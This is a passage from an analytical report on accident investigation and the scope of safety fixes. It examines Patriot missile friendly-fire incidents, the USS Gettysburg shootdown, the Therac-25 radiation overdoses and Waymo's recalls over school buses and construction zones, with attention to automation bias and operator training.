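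Coalition aircraft carried identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query so that friendly forces can recognise them. The battery queried the Tornado and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the pilot and navigator did not know because some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Patriot crew saw what looked like a missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

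The Ministry of Defence reports that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained and followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command also found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But their training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

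It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The British inquiry put the time they had to decide at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. A crew trained to doubt the classification could have made some checks in a minute. If they had less than ten seconds, better training would have helped much less, and the useful changes would have been narrower criteria in the computer or a working IFF.

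### How a precaution changed the meaning of an order

After the Tornado shootdown, some commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They told their batteries to put the launchers on standby. The batteries could then stay in automatic mode, ready for ballistic missiles, but nothing would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was a reasonable response, because a short delay would probably have prevented the accident.

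On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad when Patriot units near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode, and the computer had already classified the track as a missile to engage. As soon as a launcher became ready, it fired. Its missile hit one of the F/A-18s and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

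The order had this effect because an automatic launch requires the battery to be in automatic mode, the computer to have classified a track as a target, and a launcher to be ready. The launch happens as soon as the last of these conditions is met. Before the new precaution, launchers were normally ready long before any threat appeared, so the computer's classification came last. An order to bring launchers to ready was only preparation, since there was usually nothing yet to shoot at. With the launchers on standby, the classification came first, and the same order met the last remaining condition and triggered the launch.

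As intended, the precaution prevented any missile from launching until a person acted. But that person did not know, or did not remember, that this action was the decision to fire. Of the four conditions on which a procedure depends, effect was the one that failed. The director carried out the order without difficulty, but nobody in the headquarters wanted the result. In semi-automatic mode the order would have been harmless, because the computer would still have waited for someone to authorise the shot. The director therefore needed to know the batteries' mode to understand the order, much as the technician at the chemical plant needed to know the mode to understand what 60 meant.

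This explanation relies heavily on Hawley, and other accounts differ on important points. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's summary, which said that two batteries each mistook the aircraft for a missile, that their reports reinforced each other, and that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. If the director meant to fire, misplaced confidence in the track would be enough to explain the accident, and the standby precaution had little to do with it.

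However, CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, supports the account of an automatic launch. It reports that the operator ordered the firing units to switch to operate, and the system engaged by itself a few seconds later. This suggests that the launchers were on standby by then. Hawley's accounts differ on when the practice of keeping them on standby began. In 2011 he wrote that it followed both shoot-downs, but in 2017 he placed its start between them. It probably began after the Tornado shoot-down and spread after the F/A-18 one. Central Command's summary may have described the order to switch to operate as a launch order because it resulted in a launch.

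The sources also disagree about the track. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference between radars, and thinks the missile flew toward a target that did not exist, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. CNA holds that the track was a real aircraft that the computer misclassified. An American surveillance aircraft had been tracking both F/A-18s and reporting them as friendly, but the Patriot system had not matched that information to its own tracks. CNA also found that the operator had not examined the track before giving the order. On either account, a person who doubted the computer had some reason to check the track.

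An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Washington Post reported that Central Command ultimately decided no disciplinary action was warranted. A reprimand would have addressed the visible failure, but the next director would still have had the same three conditions to keep in mind.

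### Rarely wrong, and wrong in two launches out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, and three airmen died. The rate is imprecise because there were so few engagements, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 per cent. Even 2 per cent would be alarming for a weapon that its crews had learned to trust without question.

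Patriot's error rate looks much lower when measured against all friendly flights. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft roughly once in every 20,500. Both figures are correct, and they differ because friendly flights outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, a computer can classify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it calls for a launch. For example, if it mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate), it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false.

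An operator who learned from ordinary shifts would therefore come to see the system as very reliable, and for most tracks it would be. But that experience is a poor guide to the few tracks that the computer selects as targets. Air defence crews can easily acquire automation bias and rarely unlearn it through experience, because they may serve for years without seeing a false alarm that matters.

Hawley found that operational tests before the war had shown the Army that the computer could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades had not fully corrected this, and the crews' training and written procedures did not mention it. Developers had assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody had tested whether they could. Meanwhile, the operators' units were teaching them that the computer did not make such mistakes, so the operators were not checking for them.

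The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that taught "rote drills" instead of high-level judgement, and said the system was "too lethal" for crews trained to so limited a standard. The Army had judged readiness by drills, so a crew could excel on every measure it used and still have no practice in doubting a track. Patriot's built-in simulator made this worse. A 1988 review, cited in *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)* (Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues, 2012), found that the simulator offered so few scenarios that trainees learned where and when each target would appear. The 2012 paper also describes a 1990s experiment with 28 Patriot teams. Teams that had worked together longer performed better, but only on tasks they routinely practised, and the advantage disappeared when the information about an unknown aircraft conflicted.

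### Taking away the authority to fire

The quickest response to the F/A-18 shootdown came from the Air Force, which controls the operations of Patriot units. It barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. This procedural fix is more reliable than the standby precaution because it does not depend on a crew's understanding of automatic mode and requires approval from someone with a wider view of the airspace.

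The rule also came close to switching Patriot off, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission to fire. Hawley writes that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Patriot units shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they also launched nothing else during the invasion, so there is no way to judge the rule by its results. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

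### From vigilance to expertise

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, emailed the Army Research Laboratory to ask how to establish vigilance at the right moment. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train, rather than simply proposing a reminder to stay alert or a new drill. The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

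The team concluded that lapses of attention resulted from decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. It recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers would really make the firing decisions, and that it reconsider how much expertise the job required. The team wrote in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) that a real decision requires a person to work through the problem consciously, and that going along with the computer's recommendation does not count. By this standard, nobody decided to shoot at the F/A-18, although a person ordered the launch.

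The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but did not suit conditions in Iraq well. It called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It put at least as much weight on equipment problems that better-trained crews would still have faced. IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. It also found that a Patriot battery could be left with almost no information from other units.

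The Army then developed a major software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that had shown up in Iraq. It also tried out a new fire coordination centre at battalion level, so that engagement decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. A unit began training for the user test in autumn 2005. Hawley's team watched the preparations and warned that the unit was completing its scheduled training events without reaching the required performance. In the 2006 test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to such errors, including lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent".

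The errors came back even though the software, the command arrangement and the people had changed, which is some of the best evidence that the accidents had an underlying cause the early fixes had not removed. This does not show that the upgrade was useless. The test crews were poorly prepared, and Hawley himself warned that this undermined the test as a measure of the software. He also gives no count of errors to compare with earlier tests. But Army evaluators concluded that operating the upgraded system required more training than the Army's standard provided. Yet the request to release the software to units contained little about these problems and, in Hawley's description, the usual assurances that all was well.

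### Weapon Safe

The Army eventually replaced the standby precaution with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, Patriot cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. Crews therefore no longer have to keep the launchers on standby as a makeshift safeguard against automatic firing.

Under Weapon Safe, the last step before firing is consent, an action with only one meaning. An operator can bring a launcher to ready without firing it, because the computer still requires that consent. Even if a director forgets which mode the batteries are in, the order given on 2 April would only bring the launchers to ready. Weapon Safe is therefore a good engineered fix for the mechanism in Hawley's account of the F/A-18.

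Requiring the crew's consent before launch would have done less for the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile themselves after the track had met all the criteria. If that is right, they had already given something very like consent. A crew that trusts the computer will press the button when the computer recommends it, so the extra step takes time without adding judgement. To prevent that kind of accident, the operator needs a reason to doubt the track and enough knowledge to check it. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that each design improvement also required more training, because it changed how crews were supposed to use the system.

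To show what such training would look like, the team and the Army's Air Defense School built a demonstration around *deliberate practice*, in which learners repeatedly work on tasks that stretch them and get feedback from an expert. Experienced air defenders taught soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, using stand-alone simulators and specially written lessons. According to Armed Forces Journal, the results were positive. Afterwards the Army let units acquire the simulators but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

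A simulator is easier to adopt than a teaching method because a unit can order it and an administrator can record its arrival. Deliberate practice needs expert instructors and soldiers who stay long enough to benefit, but the Army's personnel system moved people on before they became proficient. Hawley and colleagues had already named training time and career patterns as obstacles in a 2006 study. Brooks and colleagues report that Israeli operators, by contrast, needed more than 30 months of combined training and unit experience to become senior tactical control officers. They give no figures on whether Israeli crews made fewer identification errors, so the comparison shows only that an army could choose to give its operators that much time.

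### What had changed by 2017

Fourteen years after the accidents, Hawley's assessment was mixed. He thought the most important improvement was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added oversight to the chain of people who approve an engagement. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught students to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. These changes directly address automation bias and do much more than tell crews to be careful.

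However, he found that the Army had not made training substantially longer and had mostly added items to existing courses. Operators still did not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient. In operational tests, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when crews met situations they had not trained for. This suggests that crews had learned how to recognise the accidents of 2003 better than how to handle an unfamiliar computer error.

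Much of the evidence against the Army comes from one man, who had predicted the problem in 1992 and whose main training proposal the Army did not adopt. He may have been inclined to pessimism, but others reached compatible conclusions. According to a 2011 report in Armed Forces Journal, the Pentagon's director of operational testing said of a later user test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017), written for a different Army institute, found that most air defenders still received training that favoured technical knowledge over decision-making.

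Graves and colleagues also found some evidence for the Army's case. They watched two battalions go through certification before overseas missions. Crews fought three or four simulated air battles a day and reviewed each one afterwards. The people running the simulation added plausible surprises and changed the scenarios as they went, sometimes in response to what a crew had just said over the radio. This training addresses the complaint about rote drills, at least for units about to deploy. But in one unit, a private routinely filled the post of tactical control assistant, which normally belongs to a sergeant, and many of the soldiers who trained batteries had received little preparation for teaching.

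The researchers developed a desktop trainer that gave less experienced soldiers ambiguous air defence problems to solve. Soldiers who used it reported significant improvement in 6 of 11 areas. These self-ratings show that the soldiers found the trainer useful, but not whether they would make better decisions about a doubtful track. A stronger test would put crews with and without this training through the same unfamiliar scenario and count the friendly aircraft each group shot down.

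### USS Gettysburg

Friendly fire in air defence has since recurred in a different service with a different weapon. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, operating in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets within about a minute. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that one missile hit and the other passed a plane length or two behind its target. The crew also treated a third Super Hornet as a possible threat but did not fire at it. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both aviators in the downed aircraft ejected safely.

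The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the ship's identification equipment had been faulty and that the sailors on duty at the consoles did not know it. This resembles the Tornado case more than the F/A-18 case of 2003. Identification failed without warning the people who relied on it, although the fault was in the Tornado itself in 2003 and on the ship in 2024. With such a fault, a friendly aircraft can appear not to reply, just as an enemy would, and an operator who believes the equipment is working will take the silence as evidence of a threat.

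That common feature is too broad to make the *Gettysburg* case a recurrence of the Patriot accidents. The two services use different systems, and nobody has shown that a fix to Patriot would have helped the cruiser. But the common feature does point to a kind of corrective action that the British chose in 2004. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and also recommended modifying the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure would set off the cockpit warning. A crew can follow a procedure for flying without IFF only if they know it isn't working.

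The Navy has responded with software repairs and 15 training initiatives. The repairs may remove the particular faults that misled the watchstanders, but the effects of the repairs and the training are not yet known. Patriot's history suggests that the Navy could test them by disabling part of a ship's identification equipment during an exercise, without telling the watchstanders, and seeing whether they notice before they fire.

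## Repairing only the failure that was seen: Therac-25 and Waymo

Repairing equipment instead of rewriting instructions does not always avoid the problem, because a repair can be just as narrow as an instruction. The most convincing fixes to the 737 MAX and to Patriot changed the machine, but other repairs have left serious faults in place. In the 1980s the maker of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, altered its switches and software after massive overdoses, and faults that the repairs had not touched then caused more overdoses. Since 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo has had similar trouble with software updates, so far with much less harm.

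The *scope* of a fix is the range of failures it prevents. A narrow fix removes only the fault that investigators found. A broader fix removes the class of faults it belongs to, and a still broader one changes the condition that lets such faults cause harm. At the chemical plant, replacing the sensor that dropped out would be a narrow fix. The mode alarm would also cover a loose cable or a power cut, and the device that opens the cooling valve at 70 degrees would protect the tank from any failure except a jammed valve.

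Engineers who don't know which sensor failed can't be sure of replacing the right one, but they can still add a valve that opens at 70 degrees, because they know a hot tank is dangerous. A fix that acts directly on the harm can therefore work even when the diagnosis is wrong, as it often is after a puzzling accident. But the valve will sometimes spoil a batch that was in no danger.

### Two beams and a turntable

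Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven Therac-25 machines in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses public documents to reconstruct how six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the machine fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays, and a filter evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in either of the wrong positions, it hit the patient at full strength.

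AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had hardware *interlocks*, independent circuits and mechanisms that blocked the beam if the set-up was wrong. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and reused some of the code from older machines. *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that AECL's first safety analysis left out the software, even though the machine's safety depended almost entirely on it.

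### The suspected microswitch

The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. A woman felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal single treatment is around 200. The physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers replied that it could not, and the company changed nothing.

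In July, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed that it had given no dose. The operator pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine stopped again. After the fifth stop, it shut down. The patient felt burning in her hip, and AECL later estimated her dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

AECL could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected that one of three *microswitches*, small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, had failed briefly and that the computer might have registered the wrong position. AECL admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of this. It nevertheless modified the switches and the software that read them, and claimed that the new arrangement was at least 100,000 times safer.

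Even if that number was right for the switches, it didn't show how much safer the machine was for patients. Suppose the switches had caused half the risk of an overdose. Making them 100,000 times safer would remove almost all of that half, so the machine as a whole would be about twice as safe. If the switches had caused a tenth of the risk, the machine would be about 11 per cent safer, and if they had caused none, it would be no safer. AECL had calculated how much the repair would reduce the fault it suspected, but it did not know how much of the risk came from that fault.

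While AECL worked on the repair, it told hospitals to check the turntable's position by eye before each treatment. Once they had the modified switches, it told them they could go back to normal procedures. The modification was based on a guess about what had gone wrong, and it replaced a crude check that did not depend on that guess.

In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a broader fix, a separate device to measure the turntable's position without relying on the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for such a device in November, before four of the six overdoses. It also asked AECL to make a dose-rate fault end the treatment, so that the operator could no longer resume by pressing P. AECL did not install the device and only reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

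The next accident was in Yakima, Washington, in December 1985. Leveson and Turner note that AECL had modified the machine there because of the Hamilton accident. A woman treated on it developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital wrote to AECL, which replied in February 1986 that neither the machine nor operator error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

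### Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed X for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. The operator noticed, moved the cursor up to change the X to an E, returned to the bottom of the screen and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also displayed a dose of 6 units out of 202, so the operator pressed P to continue. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the second shock came. Nobody in the control room saw or heard this, because the camera was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

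AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and suggested the patient had received an electric shock. Independent engineers found no electrical problem, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction and saw the same message. The second patient died within three weeks, and the first died later that year.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, managed to reproduce the error message, which AECL had failed to do. He and the operator repeated the entries until it came back, and found that it depended on typing speed. After an operator entered a prescription, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but because of a programming error the software checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If an operator corrected the mode from X-ray to electron and returned to the bottom of the screen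 within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray strength. AECL's engineers had probably typed too slowly to trigger the fault, while an operator with months of practice was much more likely to type fast enough.

The low reading had a simple physical cause. The strong, unspread beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, and they registered almost nothing.

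In a letter on 15 April, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open, so that nobody could use it to edit a prescription. This was quick and cheap, and more reliable than asking operators to type slowly. The FDA objected that the letter did not explain the danger or convey much urgency. The fix also blocked only the usual way of triggering one programming error, and left the rest of the machine unchanged.

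The Therac-20 provides the best evidence for a broader fix. It had the same programming error that killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked independent hardware interlocks. Students at a Chicago hospital sometimes triggered the error on the Therac-20 by entering data in unusual ways, but its interlocks stopped the beam and the error only blew a fuse.

### Why operators pressed on

Operators who pressed P after the machine reported a malfunction had little way of knowing that a patient might be in danger. Most of the messages were just the word "malfunction" with a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not explain the numbers, and the maintenance manual did not suggest that any of them meant danger to a patient. Number 54 meant that the dose was either too high or too low, and the display beside it indicated that it was too low.

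These messages were also common. A therapist at another clinic told investigators that on some days the machine produced about 40 dose-rate malfunctions, all of which looked like underdoses. Operators normally responded by pressing P, which was nearly always right because a patient who has received too little radiation needs the rest of it. One operator was told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

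Telling staff to investigate every malfunction would have made little difference. The machine stopped 40 times a day, so they would have had to ignore the instruction or stop treating patients. Warnings would have been useful only if the machine had stopped less often for trivial reasons and shown a different message for dangerous faults, and only AECL could make those changes.

### A counter that reached 256

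AECL and the FDA were still negotiating a permanent plan when the sixth overdose happened, again in Yakima, on 17 January 1987. The operator had turned the turntable to the light position to line up the patient, then pressed a button to set up the treatment. The beam came on at full strength with the turntable still there. The machine paused and showed a very low dose, and the operator pressed P. The patient, who died in April, probably received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended total of 86.

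The cause was a counter in the set-up software, and had nothing to do with switches or typing speed. During set-up, the software ran the same test hundreds of times, adding one to the counter on each pass and checking the turntable if the counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the button on one of those passes. A tester who repeated the operator's actions ten times, pressing the button at random moments, would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing the fault (1 − (255/256)¹⁰).

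AECL fixed the fault with a trivial change, making the software set the variable to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding one to it. This repair and the one to the editing software at Tyler each fully corrected their own fault, but neither would have prevented the other accident. A device that independently measured the turntable's position and blocked the beam when it was wrong would probably have stopped the second Yakima overdose, and one that cut off the beam when a single pulse was too strong would have limited the harm at Tyler as well.

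In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart recommended that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment until AECL had made permanent changes. AECL's final plan, completed in July, included an independent circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, a separate device to measure the turntable's position, clearer messages, and software that ended treatment after any dose fault. The first three overdoses have no confirmed cause, so nobody can say which software repair would have prevented them, but the hardware protections could work without anyone knowing the cause. Leveson and Turner record no overdoses after these protections were added.

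However, hardware backups can lose their independence from software over time. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warned that software often controlled the hardware backups that engineers still used. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 was fairly unusual in having coding errors. In most computer-related accidents, they wrote, the programmers had left out a requirement or mishandled a condition in the environment. Waymo's trouble with school buses more closely resembles those accidents.

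### The school bus update

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo passed such a bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

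Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software classed it as blocking the bus. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all the affected cars so that staying stopped for the bus took priority, and made other improvements to how they behaved around school buses. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

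Waymo found the cause within weeks and repaired it before deciding on a recall. But in a letter of 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November that software updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five violations may not have had it yet. The five violations are therefore weak evidence that the repair failed, though the district had good reason to feel misled.

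The district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" (School Transportation News, *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*) and asked Waymo to stop operating during the morning and afternoon hours when children use the buses. The head of NHTSA's defects office then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused service at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo evidently did not pause it permanently, because one of its vehicles passed another Austin school bus at 7:55 on a Monday morning in January.

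### Stopping, asking and driving on

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of that incident on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a *remote assistance agent*, an employee who advises the cars from a distance. The question was whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent, in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the stop arms were still out and children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

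On this account, the fault that Waymo repaired in November did not return. The car stopped for the school bus, then moved off because a person gave it false information. It still passed the bus while children were getting on, which the recall was supposed to prevent. The November update had removed one cause of this failure but left at least one other.

A fix for the whole class of failure would keep the car still until the bus had withdrawn its stop arm, overriding an instruction to move from any part of the system. The car would have to detect the arm reliably, and its query to the agent suggests that its detection was uncertain. The rule could also leave the car blocking a road behind a parked bus with a broken signal. But it seems reasonable to accept some unnecessary waiting, which is usually a nuisance, to avoid wrongly moving and possibly killing a child.

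In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. This would probably be true even if the update had cut the weekly rate by two-thirds, because the faulty release was widely in use for only about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query. The agency has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. Waymo says that it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The recall did not end the violations, but there is not enough evidence to conclude that the update was useless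 or that Waymo's later work has failed.

Waymo filed two more recalls that month. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes one that followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo's update, completed on 6 November, was meant to make the cars respond better to such commands. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. This resembles the school bus cases, in which a car also stopped correctly and set off too soon, though nobody has shown that they share a cause. Still, an investigator who asked how else a Waymo might abandon a correct stop would have had reason to check how the cars responded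 to police officers as well as school buses.

### Construction zones

The other recall concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo had already tried more than one fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Some had failed to recognise the zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

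The next remedy was much broader. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better and to rank them above other freeway hazards. The cars also had to slow down whenever they detected that they might be in one, which limits the harm even if the rest of the fix fails. Remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

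Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

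The causes of the autumn incidents are not public, so it is unclear whether they are the ones Waymo addressed in June, or whether the incidents repeat the Therac-25 pattern of each repair being followed by another failure. The June remedy covered several ways of going wrong, so the incidents don't simply show that Waymo's fix was too narrow. Construction zones can look different every night, and a company can improve recognition of them in general but still fail to recognize layouts its cars have not encountered.

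These failures have to be weighed against Waymo's overall safety record. The company says that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reports. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but they needn't conflict with the recalls. A car can be much safer on average and still handle school buses and closed lanes badly, because they make up a tiny part of all driving. Human drivers also handle school buses badly. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes by drivers of all kinds, as School Transportation News reports. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, a broad restriction would reduce safety as well as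 fares, because some passengers would travel with more dangerous drivers instead.

### When a stopgap becomes a hazard

The best argument for narrow fixes is that broad ones take time, and people are exposed to the known fault while engineers design them. The consultant in Hamilton recommended an independent turntable monitor in September 1985, but AECL did not finish its plan for one until July 1987. Hospital staff could tape over a key in a few minutes. A *stopgap*, a temporary measure to reduce the danger until a lasting fix is ready, is often the right first step.

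A stopgap can delay the lasting fix. Suppose a fault causes one accident a month, and engineers need six months to remove it. There will be six accidents without a stopgap, and 2.4 with one that prevents 60 per cent of them. If people then relax and work on the lasting fix slows, the organisation will still be better off unless that work takes more than 15 months (15 × 0.4 = 6). But if the stopgap prevents only 10 per cent, a delay of about three weeks cancels its benefit (6.67 × 0.9 = 6). A narrow stopgap is therefore worth having only if it barely slows the search for a broader fix. The microswitch repair prevented none of the later overdoses, as far as anyone can tell, and AECL used it as a reason to consider the matter settled.

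A temporary fix also becomes dangerous when people drop other protections because of it. The hospitals did this when AECL told them to stop checking the turntable by eye. They would have lost very little by continuing to check it until someone had reproduced the fault.

Broad stopgaps are usually the better choice when nobody yet understands the cause. Waymo's freeway halt works for every kind of closed lane because it keeps the cars off freeways. When its cars had trouble with flooded roads earlier in 2026, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on the software. The risk comes when the company lifts such a restriction. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes after it lifted its freeway restriction in the spring, following the April measures, and again after it lifted the restriction in June, following the software update.

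A regulator can make it harder for a temporary fix to become permanent by default. In the flooding case, NHTSA acknowledged Waymo's interim measures but recorded that the company had not supplied a remedy, and required it to file an amended report describing one. The FDA made no such demand of AECL after the microswitch repair. It did so only after the Tyler accidents, when it declared the machine defective and required a corrective action plan.

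## What operators need to understand, and whether training supplies it

The device that opens the cooling valve at 70 degrees would protect the chemical plant even if the technician did not understand how the controller worked. But few organisations can guard against every dangerous failure in that way, so they still rely on operators to step in. After an accident, organisations often promise to train operators better, but whether that helps depends on what the operators learn.

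*Operator understanding* is the ability to predict what a system will do in a situation the operator has not practised, since an operator can get a practised one right from memory. At the plant, a trainer could ask what the controller will do if the temperature sensor drops out for a second. A technician who answers that it will switch to manual and leave the valve where it is understands that part of the system. The same technician may have no idea what happens in a power cut, so it is usually more useful to ask which dangerous situations someone would predict correctly than whether they understand the machine.

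According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots must know how the automation gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are, but they can ignore the engineering details. Similarly, the technician doesn't need to know how the sensor produces its signal. This understanding is different from knowing a procedure, because people can carry out the steps perfectly without knowing what the steps do. It is also different from trust. Patriot crews trusted their computer but couldn't predict when it would mistake an aircraft for a missile.

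An operator who knows all the rules still has to know the machine's current state, as the order to bring the Patriot launchers to ready showed.

### A panel of switches

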